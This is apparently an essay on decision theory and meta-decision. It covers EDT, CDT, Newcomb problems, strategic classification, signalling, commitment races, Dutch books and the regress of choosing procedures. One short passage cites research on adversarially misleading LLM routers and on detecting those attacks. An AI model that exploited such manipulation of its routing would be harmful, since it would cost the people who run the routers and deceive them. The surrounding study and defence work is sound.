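One can compare decision theories from outside, instead of using a theory to judge itself. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Arvid Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education. For him, the best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average utility.

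Sjölander defines EDT and CDT so that each agent relies on population averages, and adds personal decision theory, in which agents rely on what they believe each act would bring them personally. Suppose that 60% of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they didn't, and that the reverse is true for the other 40%. Under CDT everyone smokes, because smoking has the better average effect, and the average utility is 0.6. Under personal decision theory each person does what suits them, and the average is 1.

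Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal if agents have correct beliefs and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. For this theory, having correct beliefs means knowing exactly what each act would bring them, so the result is unsurprising. The theory's advantage over CDT comes from better information, and a CDT agent that used everything it knew about itself could gain much the same advantage. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers already understand CDT that way.

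The result for Newcomb's problem is more useful to someone designing a selector. The second assumption fails there, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend taking two boxes, while EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ (delta) be the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains each person x but reduces the expected contents of the opaque box by Δz, so it does better if

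Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at height and birthplace, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by $979,000. An earlier rule was to use EDT only when the forecast depends on the agent's procedure. Sjölander's condition specifies how strong that dependence must be, and with these prizes a very weak dependence is enough.

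### When information is harmful

Classifying a problem gives the agent information before it acts. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that will update its beliefs on what it learns and then maximise expected utility. Pettigrew credits this result as the inspiration for testing theories on themselves.

Let P(e) be the probability of finding e, and let E[u(a) | e] be the expected value of act a given that finding. Good's result is that

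Σ P(e) · max over a of E[u(a) | e] ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) · E[u(a) | e]

The agent picks the best act for each finding on the left side, and one act for all findings on the right. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks can still pick the same act whatever it finds.

The patient with two possible illnesses had an expected value of 6 without a test. A perfect test would raise this to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.6. A test that is right 80% of the time for each illness would raise it to 8.04, and one that is no better than a coin toss would leave it at 6.

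Good's theorem covers only free information, so it is consistent with the earlier example, in which a selector did worse than using one procedure throughout when its classifier mislabelled 20% of the common problems. That loss came entirely from the overhead of 0.5 per problem. An agent must also know how reliable its classifier is, because if it trusts the labels too much, it may follow them when it should ignore them.

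Information can be harmful even when it is free and accurate, if someone else responds to what the agent will do with it. Consider Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A 99% accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in the larger box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing the money there, would take that box alone. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent receives an average of

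0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If the predictor knew that the agent had to choose blindfolded, the agent would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and receive an average of $990,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 in advance for a blindfold. A CDT agent would gain nothing from a blindfold, since it takes both boxes either way.

Good's theorem fails here because it uses the same P(e) on both sides. The probability of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do on seeing it, so planning to take the best act for each finding changes how likely the findings are. A classifier that distinguishes more situations can hurt a selector in the same way. If the portfolio contains only EDT and CDT, a selector that can't tell whether the box is full can use EDT and average $990,000, while one that can tell averages $11,000 with either theory.

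### Choosing a whole policy

The agent doesn't need a blindfold if it can see the million and still take one box. An updateless agent can do this because it compares the average results of whole policies, each of which assigns an action to every possible observation. There are four policies for the transparent boxes, leaving aside random choices.

| If the larger box is full | If it is empty | Average winnings |
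|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the larger box contains the million and to take the $1,000 when that box is empty. This does slightly better than wearing the blindfold because the agent can use what it sees.

Every selector is also a policy, because the agent's observations determine the label, the label determines the procedure, and the procedure determines the act. If the procedure involves chance, the policy does too. Since the best policy is chosen from a set that includes every selector's policy, it is at least as good, judged in advance, as the best selector. In the transparent problem, the best policy averages $979,010 more than any selector that can see the money and can choose only between EDT and CDT. The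 comparison assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, as they do in fair problems, and not on how the agent's code produces it.

Choosing policies instead of acts reduces the disagreement between the theories but does not remove it, because they can still value a policy differently. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* points out that valuing an act or a policy requires specifying what one imagines being different, what stays fixed, and what may change as a result. Updateless CDT and FDT specify this differently, so they still disagree about the prisoner's dilemma against an identical program.

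Finding the best policy is also harder than choosing the best act. An agent that can observe 20 yes-or-no features may see any of 1,048,576 combinations. With two acts available, the number of policies is 2 to the power of 1,048,576, which has more than 300,000 digits. A selector that sorts the same observations into ten fixed types and has four procedures can assign procedures to types in only 1,048,576 ways. Classifying first therefore makes the search small enough that a computer could check every option, but it may exclude the best policy.

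An agent that has found the best policy may later have reason to abandon it, even when no predictor is involved. One example is the problem of the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. Oesterheld lists it among the cases where choosing a policy differs from choosing single acts. A driver will pass two identical exits and won't remember at the second whether there was an earlier one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver can't choose at random, the best policy is to keep driving. But a driver who reaches an exit and thinks it equally likely to be either one values leaving at 2, which looks better than the 1 from driving on. A driver who acts on this reasoning leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

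The temptation to take both boxes is stronger when the boxes are transparent, because the agent can see the million and knows what each act will bring. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. A causalist can say that the best policy gives the agent a better opportunity, but that taking only one box then leaves some of the available money behind.

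Some philosophers defend *resolute choice*, which Pettigrew describes as using a decision theory to choose a strategy and then keeping to it, even when one would later prefer something else. This would also help the cautious agent with the broker, because the agent would decide beforehand to take the certain £1 million and keep to that decision when the choice came up.

But it is hard to explain why an earlier preference should outweigh a later one. When Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast, he expects the Sirens' song to distort his judgement, so he has a reason to trust his earlier self. An agent looking at a full box lacks that reason, because it has the same values as before and knows more. A designer can avoid the difficulty by building an agent that follows the policy. But a person who has only resolved to take one box must still turn down a visible $1,000, and a good predictor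 will have forecast whether they would.

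## How other agents can exploit the classification

An agent that changes procedures to suit the situation gives other people a reason to influence how it sees the situation. The organiser of Skalse's two boxes had to work out the agent's final choice, but most opponents only need to know roughly what the agent looks for and how it responds.

Other agents who know how an agent classifies situations and responds to them can exploit this in two ways. They can fake the features that the classifier uses, for instance by posing as a trustworthy partner, so that it gets the type wrong. They can also let the classifier work correctly and profit from the response, for instance by making a real threat to an agent that is known to give in. A more accurate classifier helps against impostors, but it doesn't protect against real threats and may attract more of them.

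### Faking the features

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. But as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification*, parents who knew this could fill the attic with unread books. They model the problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and may then change his features at some cost. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features, but the Contestant wants to be accepted and will change his features if doing so costs less than acceptance is worth to him.

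Because the Jury knows this, it can allow for the faking in advance. Suppose a school wants to admit only families with at least 50 books, a place is worth $200 to any family, and books cost $10 each. A family will buy up to 19 books, since 20 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school requires 50 books, every family with 31 or more gets in. If it requires 69, a family with 50 books buys 19 more and gets in, while a family with 49 would need 20 and so doesn't buy any.

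The school now admits exactly the families it wanted, but those with 50 to 68 books have to buy books they don't need. This costs an average of $100 per family if the families are spread evenly across that range. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this kind of expense the cost of strategy. It falls on qualified people, whom the school could have identified without the expense if nobody had been tempted to cheat.

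Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when each set of features has a fixed cost and changing from one set to another costs the difference. The classifier accepts everyone whose features have a high enough cost, and ignores anything people can change for free. For costs in general, they proved that even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also treats the best classifier as infeasible to compute and studies classifiers that are only locally optimal.

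Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a partly wrong estimate of how hard gaming was for the spammers. They consider keeping the classifier secret an unreliable defense, because the details may leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

Language-model routers have the same weakness. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) misled both open-source and commercial routers into choosing the more expensive model in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found existing routers vulnerable in *RerouteGuard*, though their detector caught over 99% of the attacks they tested.

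### Imitating the signals of cooperators

An agent might sort other people into cooperators and defectors and use a different procedure for each. Evolutionary theorists have studied what happens when the two groups can send signals. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson imagines a population stuck in an inferior pattern of behaviour. A mutant appears that gives a "secret handshake", a signal that doesn't affect payoffs, and cooperates only with others that give it. It treats everyone else as they treat each other, so it does as well as they do when it meets them and better when it meets its own kind.

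In a game where both players want to coordinate, the handshake moves the population to the better pattern permanently. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the improvement is only temporary, because a later mutant can give the handshake and then defect.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens after the imitators take over. A new group can arise with a different handshake, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. As mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. Raising the reward for defecting against a cooperator usually reduced cooperation, but in some cases increased it.

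*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar pattern for signals that require the sender to give up some payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection was more common, and most encounters paired a cooperator with a defector. In the stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does, nearly everyone came to cooperate. A false signal is much less of a threat when its sender has nothing to gain from betrayal.

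The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to be disposed to cooperate with people who have the same disposition, even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Whether he was right depends on how well people recognise each other. Take the payoffs from the earlier repeated game: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. A share r of the population consists of conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with partners they recognise as like themselves. Two of them recognise each other with probability p and otherwise both defect. A defector fools one of them with probability q. Their average payoffs are

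conditional cooperator: r(1 + 2p) + (1 − r)(1 − q)

defector: 1 + 4rq

A conditional cooperator gains 2 whenever it recognises another, and loses 1 whenever a defector fools it. A defector gains 4 from each successful deception. The conditional cooperators do better only if

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r)

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
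| 90% | 2.06 |

A population might be half defectors and half conditional cooperators who recognise each other 80% of the time. If defectors fool the conditional cooperators 20% of the time, the conditional cooperators get an average payoff of 1.7 and the defectors get 1.4. If defectors fool them 40% of the time, these averages become 1.6 and 1.8.

The requirement is hardest to meet when conditional cooperators are rare, because they seldom meet each other. With p/q equal to 4, they do better only if they already make up more than 20% of the population. If the more successful group grows, conditional cooperators spread when they start above that share and die out when they start below it. When p/q is 2 or less, they do worse whatever their share, so a signal that defectors can copy perfectly is useless.

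The formula also treats the population as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective. He suggests that the argument may apply only to a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers. People who choose their own dispositions might also choose to become better impostors, which would raise q and could reverse the result.

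### When recognising a threat rewards it

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or drive on. The table gives the agent's payoff followed by the opponent's.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent drives on | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the opponent has committed to driving on, and the agent correctly recognises this. The agent swerves, since it gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving on. But an opponent who knows the agent responds this way can get 4 by committing, instead of the 3 each would get if both swerved.

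An agent that could not detect commitments would give opponents less reason to make them. If the agent swerved at random half the time, an opponent would average 2 by either swerving or driving on, so committing would gain it nothing. If the agent can detect a commitment and responds by swerving, the opponent's payoff from committing doubles to 4. Free and accurate information can therefore leave the agent worse off, as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

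Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested how well such commitments work against programs that learn. Their "Bully" strategy always makes the move that earns it the most when the opponent responds in its own best interest, so in Chicken it always drives on. A more forgiving strategy, "Godfather", offers to cooperate and punishes any refusal in the next round by limiting the opponent to the highest payoff it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

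The opponents were two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates each move's payoff from experience. Only one stored its own previous move. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. They also used an assurance game, in which matching the other player's move matters most and both do best by cooperating. The table gives the average payoffs for Bully and Godfather.

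| Game | Strategy | Against learner without memory | Against learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Bully | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Chicken | Godfather | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Bully | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Godfather | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | Bully | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Assurance | Godfather | 1.39 | 2.81 |

In Chicken, both learners ended up swerving and earned about 1.5 a round. They were responding correctly to an opponent that would not change, and better learning would only have made them give in sooner. A stubborn opponent doesn't always harm the other side, though. In the assurance game, Bully always cooperated, and the learners did better by cooperating too than they usually did when paired with each other.

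Bully does badly against another Bully. In Chicken, two Bullies crash in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers would cooperate and get 3 each. The slides for the same work by Stone and Littman, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, advise opponents of such strategies to "Feign stupidity!", since nobody gains by threatening an agent that can't understand the threat.

More sophisticated learning algorithms, which choose their moves partly to influence what an opponent will learn, can end up in the same trap. *The Danger of Arrogance* (2024) notes that one of them, LOLA, learns to cooperate with copies of itself in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that such algorithms can reach catastrophic outcomes when they play each other in Chicken. A malicious opponent could therefore do damage just by using the same algorithm.

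An agent can try to deter commitments by refusing to give in to them. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 4 and 0, an agent that always drives on against a committed opponent gets 0 when the opponent commits anyway, and 3 when the refusal deters the opponent and both swerve. An agent that gives in gets 1 every time. Refusing is better if it deters more than a third of the opponents who would otherwise commit.

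In a repeated game, the agent can punish bullying. A player who drives on while the agent swerves gains 1 compared with mutual swerving. If the agent drives on in the next round, the bully can get at most 1 instead of 3, so one round of punishment usually makes bullying unprofitable. But if the bully doesn't back down, the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by swerving. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore look for behaviour that punishes a bully enough while lowering the punisher's own payoff as little as possible.

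### Races to commit first

If committing first is an advantage, each side has a reason to commit before the other. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this is dangerous for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts. Such an agent doesn't consider whether somebody deliberately made its options bad. It gives in to a threat whenever giving in leads to a better result than resisting, so other agents have a reason to threaten it early. Some will commit before they know whom they are dealing with, which could be disastrous.

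Chicken illustrates the effect. Suppose each player can wait or race to commit. If both wait, both swerve and get 3. If only one races, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, they commit simultaneously and crash with probability x, and otherwise each is equally likely to commit first.

| | Other player waits | Other player races |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 3 | 1 |
| Agent races | 4 | 2.5 × (1 − x) |

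When x is below 60%, racing is better whatever the other player does, so both race and average at most 2.5, although each would get 3 if both waited. The choice of whether to race is then a prisoner's dilemma. When x is above 60%, an agent that expects the other to race should wait, and the choice is itself a game of Chicken. Littman and Stone noticed the same thing about learners, who might each put off learning as long as possible so that the other has to adapt first.

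A race to commit first is especially bad for a selector because it rewards agents for committing before they look at the situation, and the selector's advantage comes from looking before it chooses a procedure. An agent could instead commit to a conditional policy, such as swerving for those who would swerve for it and driving straight at everyone else. This works between two agents that agree on what counts as a fair result, but they crash if they disagree and each has committed to resisting anything it considers unfair.

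Nobody has found a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating one another until they had committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the proposal would prevent a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Others have suggested a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side could withdraw after learning what the other had done. But both sides would have to accept the delay, and deciding whether to withdraw could lead to another race.

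### Whether switching theories loses money for certain

An agent that uses EDT for some problems and CDT for others may seem inconsistent, and inconsistent preferences can expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens.

A trader can easily exploit a careless selector. Suppose the agent has to leave written instructions for Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has already made its forecast. The instructions say to take both boxes. The trader points out how accurate the predictor is, the classifier picks EDT, and the agent pays $1 to change the instructions to taking one box. The trader then points out that the boxes' contents can no longer change, the classifier picks CDT, and the agent pays another $1 to change the instructions back. The agent now has the same instructions as before and $2 less, and the trader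 can repeat the process.

An agent that used either theory throughout would pay for at most one of these changes. But the loss comes from a classifier that reacts to the trader's wording, since both remarks were true all along. If the label depended only on facts about the predictor, the agent would also pay at most once. The agent could instead keep its first label until it learned something new, though it would then be slower to correct a mistake.

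A subtler danger is that the two theories can price the same bet differently. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a short note later replaced by a better version of the argument, Demski argued that a bookmaker can exploit a CDT agent in some problems where the agent's estimate of what an act would cause differs from its estimate of what will happen given that act. A selector uses both kinds of estimate. If a bookmaker can find a bet that the agent prices by EDT at one time and by CDT at another, they can sell it to the agent at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one.

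Using one theory throughout doesn't make an agent safe, however. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already predicted the choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to choose.

At least one box must contain $3, so a CDT agent must value one of them at $1.50 or more, as in Spencer's case with the envelope, and it buys that box for $1. But the seller predicts the choice correctly three times in four, so the chosen box contains $0.75 on average and the agent loses an average of $0.25 per purchase. An EDT agent values each box at $0.75 conditional on choosing it, so it buys neither.

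Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a Dutch book over time. Suppose that on the day before the sale, the agent can pay $0.20 to cancel the sale. The agent foresees that it will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It loses $0.20 for certain, although it could have kept its money by declining both the cancellation and the boxes.

The seller's inside knowledge explains the loss, but a causalist cannot excuse it by saying that anyone can lose money to someone better informed, because the agent knows how accurate the seller is and is free to walk away. A selector that recognises the seller as a predictor and switches to EDT keeps its money. Avoiding a sure loss depends on how the agent's choices fit together across the whole series of trades, and using one theory or several does not guarantee that they will.

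### What the defences cost

A signal that is hard to fake can keep impostors out, but it has to be easier to produce for the people it is meant to identify. In the population where half are conditional cooperators, these cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and are fooled by defectors 20% of the time. A defector that could raise its success rate from 20% to 80% by faking the signal would gain 1.2 per encounter, so producing the signal must reduce its payoff by at least 1.2 to deter it. If the signal also reduced the cooperators' payoff by 1.2, their average would fall from 1.7 to 0.5, which is less than the 1 that everyone gets when all defect.

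A long record of kept promises comes closer to what is needed, because a defector would have to give up many chances to defect to build one. But it does little to help an honest stranger, who has no record yet, and it doesn't protect against someone who behaves well for years to cheat once when the stakes are high.

The agent can also ignore any feature that an opponent controls, but it then loses whatever the feature would have revealed about honest people. In the earlier example with procedures A and B, selection gained 0.4 per problem compared with always using A. That gain disappears if opponents can disguise about 5% of the A problems that the classifier would otherwise label correctly. If they can disguise more than that, the agent should always use A. If they disguise none, an agent that ignores the features loses the full 0.4.

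Randomising can remove the reason to fake a feature. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* considers classifiers that accept people with some probability instead of always or never. The school could reject families with 40 books or fewer, accept those with 60 or more, and raise the chance of acceptance by five percentage points for each book in between. An extra book is then worth at most 5% of $200, or $10, which is what it costs, so no family gains by buying any. But the school then makes mistakes near the boundary, rejecting half of the families with exactly 50 books and accepting 45% of those with 49.

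Randomising would also protect the CDT agent from the seller of boxes. If the agent chooses a box by tossing a coin whose result the seller can't predict, the box it buys contains $1.50 on average, which leaves an average profit of $0.50. A careful seller would respond by leaving both boxes empty for any buyer she expects to toss a coin.

In Chicken, an agent could drive on 60% of the time, whatever its opponent has done. The opponent then averages 1.6 by driving on and 1.8 by swerving, so a self-interested opponent who knows the policy swerves, and the agent averages 3.6. But this policy is a commitment too, and the agent averages only 0.4 against an opponent who drives on regardless. Two agents with this policy average 1.68 each, which is better than a certain crash but much worse than the 3 they would each get if both swerved.

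The last defence is to limit how far the agent departs from a safe strategy. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player can guarantee a certain average result against any opponent, called the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent's weaknesses while guaranteeing at least that value.

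In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that picks each move at random with equal probability is guaranteed to break even on average. If its opponent has played only rock so far, the agent could switch to always playing paper. It would then win the stake each round if the opponent kept playing rock, but lose it each round if the opponent switched to scissors. A deceptive opponent could play rock for 100 rounds at $1 each, then switch to scissors when the stake is $200. If the agent instead plays paper in a fifth of the rounds and picks at random in the rest, its average gain or loss per round is at most 20% of the stake.

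The computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied when a player can exploit an opponent without risking the guarantee. In one of their methods, the player risks only what it has already won, on average, through the opponent's mistakes, meaning moves that do badly even against the safe strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no such moves, because every move averages 0 against someone who randomises evenly, so any attempt to exploit an opponent who plays rock puts the guarantee at risk. If the game had a fourth move that always lost $1, an opponent who played it once would give the agent $1 to risk.

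For a selector, this means using a safe procedure by default and switching only when past gains can cover the worst result. The agent therefore misses opportunities early on, before it has gained anything. It also has to know the safe strategy, and Jeary and Turrini note that current methods for computing one don't scale to games as large as no-limit Texas hold'em poker. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a notion of safety that accounts for the fact that the strategies players can actually compute may already be exploitable.

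None of this helps much against threats in games like Chicken, where the players' interests partly coincide. The safe strategy in Chicken is to always swerve, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1 but gives a bully exactly what it wants. An agent that wants to discourage bullies has to accept some risk of getting 0.

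## Whether deciding how to decide ever has to stop

If an agent chooses its selector by following a further procedure, it needs a way to choose that procedure too, and so on without end. Every extra level takes time or effort. The regress arises even for an agent that is certain which theory of rational choice is correct, because the difficulty is working out what to do.

An agent that had to complete every level of deciding how to decide before acting would never act, at least if each level took a second or more. But often only an observer keeps finding further levels. When a cook salts soup by taste, someone watching can ask why the cook tasted it instead of measuring the salt, and then how the cook settled on that way of choosing, but the cook can finish the soup without answering. Similarly, a selector can run without any record of how its designer chose it.

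In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind to argue against the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. On that view, the planning would need earlier planning of its own. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that a theory can lead to an infinite regress without being absurd. Game theorists, for instance, often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever. They can state this assumption in a finite form, and no player has to think through every step.

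### Lipman's model

Economists often explain a poor choice by saying that finding a better one would have taken too much thought. They then assume that the person used the best procedure, given the effort of thinking. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why someone who can't find the best act should be able to find the best procedure. Assuming that they used the best procedure for choosing a procedure raises the same question about how they found that one.

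In an example based on one of Lipman's, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, and so has all the information needed to answer, but hasn't worked out whether it is prime. Lipman represents this by letting the agent treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. He then models thinking as ruling out possibilities.

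The agent can therefore do more than take the money or the gamble. The table shows how Lipman's hierarchy of options begins.

| Level | Options added | What the agent may be unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100 or the gamble | Whether the number is prime |
| 1 | Test the number, then choose | How long the test will take |
| 2 | Study the available tests, then decide whether to use one | Whether studying them is worth the effort |

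In Lipman's model, each level keeps the earlier options and adds ways to investigate the agent's uncertainty about them. The agent is uncertain about these new options too, which leads to another level. Lipman assumes only that adding options doesn't change how the agent sees the earlier ones.

Lipman then looks for a complete set of options, in which every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about its options is itself an option. Combining all the numbered levels isn't always enough. For example, a procedure might investigate the uncertainty at level 0, then level 1, then level 2, and so on without end. No numbered level contains this procedure, because each contains only procedures that stop below some fixed level. He therefore adds such procedures in a new level above all the numbered ones, and continues from there. Mathematicians label these further levels with transfinite ordinals,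 which continue the count past all the whole numbers.

A procedure can contain only a limited number of computations, and Lipman assumes that each computation can reveal only a limited amount. So once the hierarchy is tall enough, the levels that any procedure uses all lie below some higher level in the hierarchy. The hierarchy already includes every such procedure, so the set of options is complete.

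An agent with ordinary limits doesn't need the transfinite part. If each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and each procedure has a maximum number of steps, then every procedure has a highest numbered level that it draws on. The numbered levels together therefore already form a complete set.

Lipman argues that once the set of options is complete, the agent must take the one it perceives as best, because every way of thinking more is already among the options. An agent with limited rationality can therefore still choose the best procedure, provided that "best" means best as the agent sees it.

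The agent may misjudge whether a test is worthwhile. Suppose it is 60% confident that the number is prime. The gamble then has an expected value of $80, so without a test the agent would take the $100. A test would let it choose correctly, for an average of 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $200 = $140. If the agent believes that testing would take $50 worth of effort, it takes the $100 immediately. But a computer can test a 500-digit number almost instantly, so the agent has missed an easy way to do better, even though it made the best choice given its beliefs.

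Lipman stresses that the modeller constructs the hierarchy and that the agent doesn't have to think through it. The theorem also has little bearing on real computation, because it proves that a complete set exists without showing how to build one, and it takes the agent's impressions of its options as given. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever act, since Lipman allows procedures that go on computing forever, and one of these could look best to a sufficiently confused agent. No procedure can remove all uncertainty about itself either. Economists can therefore use the theorem to answer a charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help a designer find a good selector.

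### Whether optimising undermines itself

Mongin thinks the regress is a more serious problem when the standard of rationality is optimisation. He considers a regress harmless if, from some level upwards, every level gives the same recommendation. He uses a simplified version of a model he developed with the economist Bernard Walliser in 1988 to argue that optimisation often fails this test.

Mongin's example is a firm whose best level of output depends on the wage rate. Suppose it should make 10 units when wages are low and 6 when they are high. The obvious rule is "make 10 if wages are low and 6 if they are high". But the firm has to pay programmers to work out its output, and Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it can lead to more different decisions.

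Once the firm counts the cost of looking at wages, it does better with a rule that always gives the same answer. If wages are low, it should adopt "always make 10", and if they are high, "always make 6". But picking between these rules means looking at wages again, which also has a cost. At the next level, the firm therefore replaces the rule for picking rules with one that always makes the same pick. At each level, the firm counts the cost of the level below but not of the current one, so the recommended rule keeps changing unless the best output is the same at every wage.

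In this example the firm makes 10 units when wages are low and 6 when they are high, whichever level it stops at. Only the rule for reaching the output keeps changing. That is a problem for someone who wants a complete theory of optimal choice, but it needn't trouble the firm. In other cases, Mongin notes, calculation costs can change the output too, and then it matters where the firm stops. He also grants that the regress would look very different if wages didn't affect costs at every level.

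Mongin argues more broadly that a principle of choice should be *reflectively coherent*, meaning that it gives the same result whether someone applies it only to the circumstances or also to the way they are applying it. He compares a principle that fails this test to imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant. He concludes that it is irrational to optimise in any situation where optimisation fails the test.

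One reply is that real people can't define costs beyond the first few levels, so the higher ones don't matter. Mongin answers that an economist who calls these people optimisers still has to define the higher costs, because otherwise there is no basis for calling their choices optimal. Another reply is that every principle leads to a regress. Mongin agrees, but says that in some regresses the rule eventually stops changing. For example, a firm could optimise up to a chosen level and then always keep the rule from the level below. It would no longer be fully optimising, though, and it might do badly. Mongin also admits that he has no impossibility theorem. His argument works only if defenders of optimisation have the burden of proof.

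In 2014, the philosopher Hanti Lin proposed a less demanding condition for stopping. In Lin's view, an agent may stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available acts. The agent doesn't have to show that stopping is best, which would require another calculation. Lin relates this to adaptive rationality, the idea that a rule of thumb can be rational because it suits the environment where people use it. A doctor could then reasonably follow an emergency protocol without having compared it with the alternatives.

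Lin's condition fits how people behave better than Mongin's standard does, and it lets deliberation end after a few steps. But an agent can be wrong about whether more thought would help, like the one that overestimated the effort needed to test a number. Lin's condition therefore works best for an agent with some experience of when more thought helps.

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) connects the regress with another puzzle, that a sensible procedure can lead to a foolish act. Someone looking for a hotel might decide to book the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This saves time, but they could turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and later book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Many theorists call the booking rational because a rational procedure produced it,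 but Thorstad objects that this hides the mistake.

He illustrates the objection with a well-known question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a reasonable policy for checking lets some wrong ones through. The policy can be rational even though the answer is wrong and the reasoning behind it was poor.

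Thorstad concludes that one should assess acts, procedures and ways of choosing procedures separately, asking of each whether a better option was available. He calls this *level separation*. Each level then poses an ordinary problem, so no one has to solve an infinite series of them at once. People probably face only the first few levels, since they can't act on considerations at higher levels. They often handle these problems without calculation, for instance by noticing that they feel unsure of an answer and thinking again.

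The philosopher Jon Elster suggested ending the regress by *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps. Someone booking a hotel still has to set a price limit, decide which hotels to look at first, and know when to lower their standards. They could deliberate about any of these.

Separating the levels of decision helps in judging a selector. If a selector picks CDT for a problem where EDT would have done better, that choice was a mistake, but the selector may still be the best one available. However, the levels are less separate for an agent with limited time, because time spent choosing a procedure leaves less time to use it.

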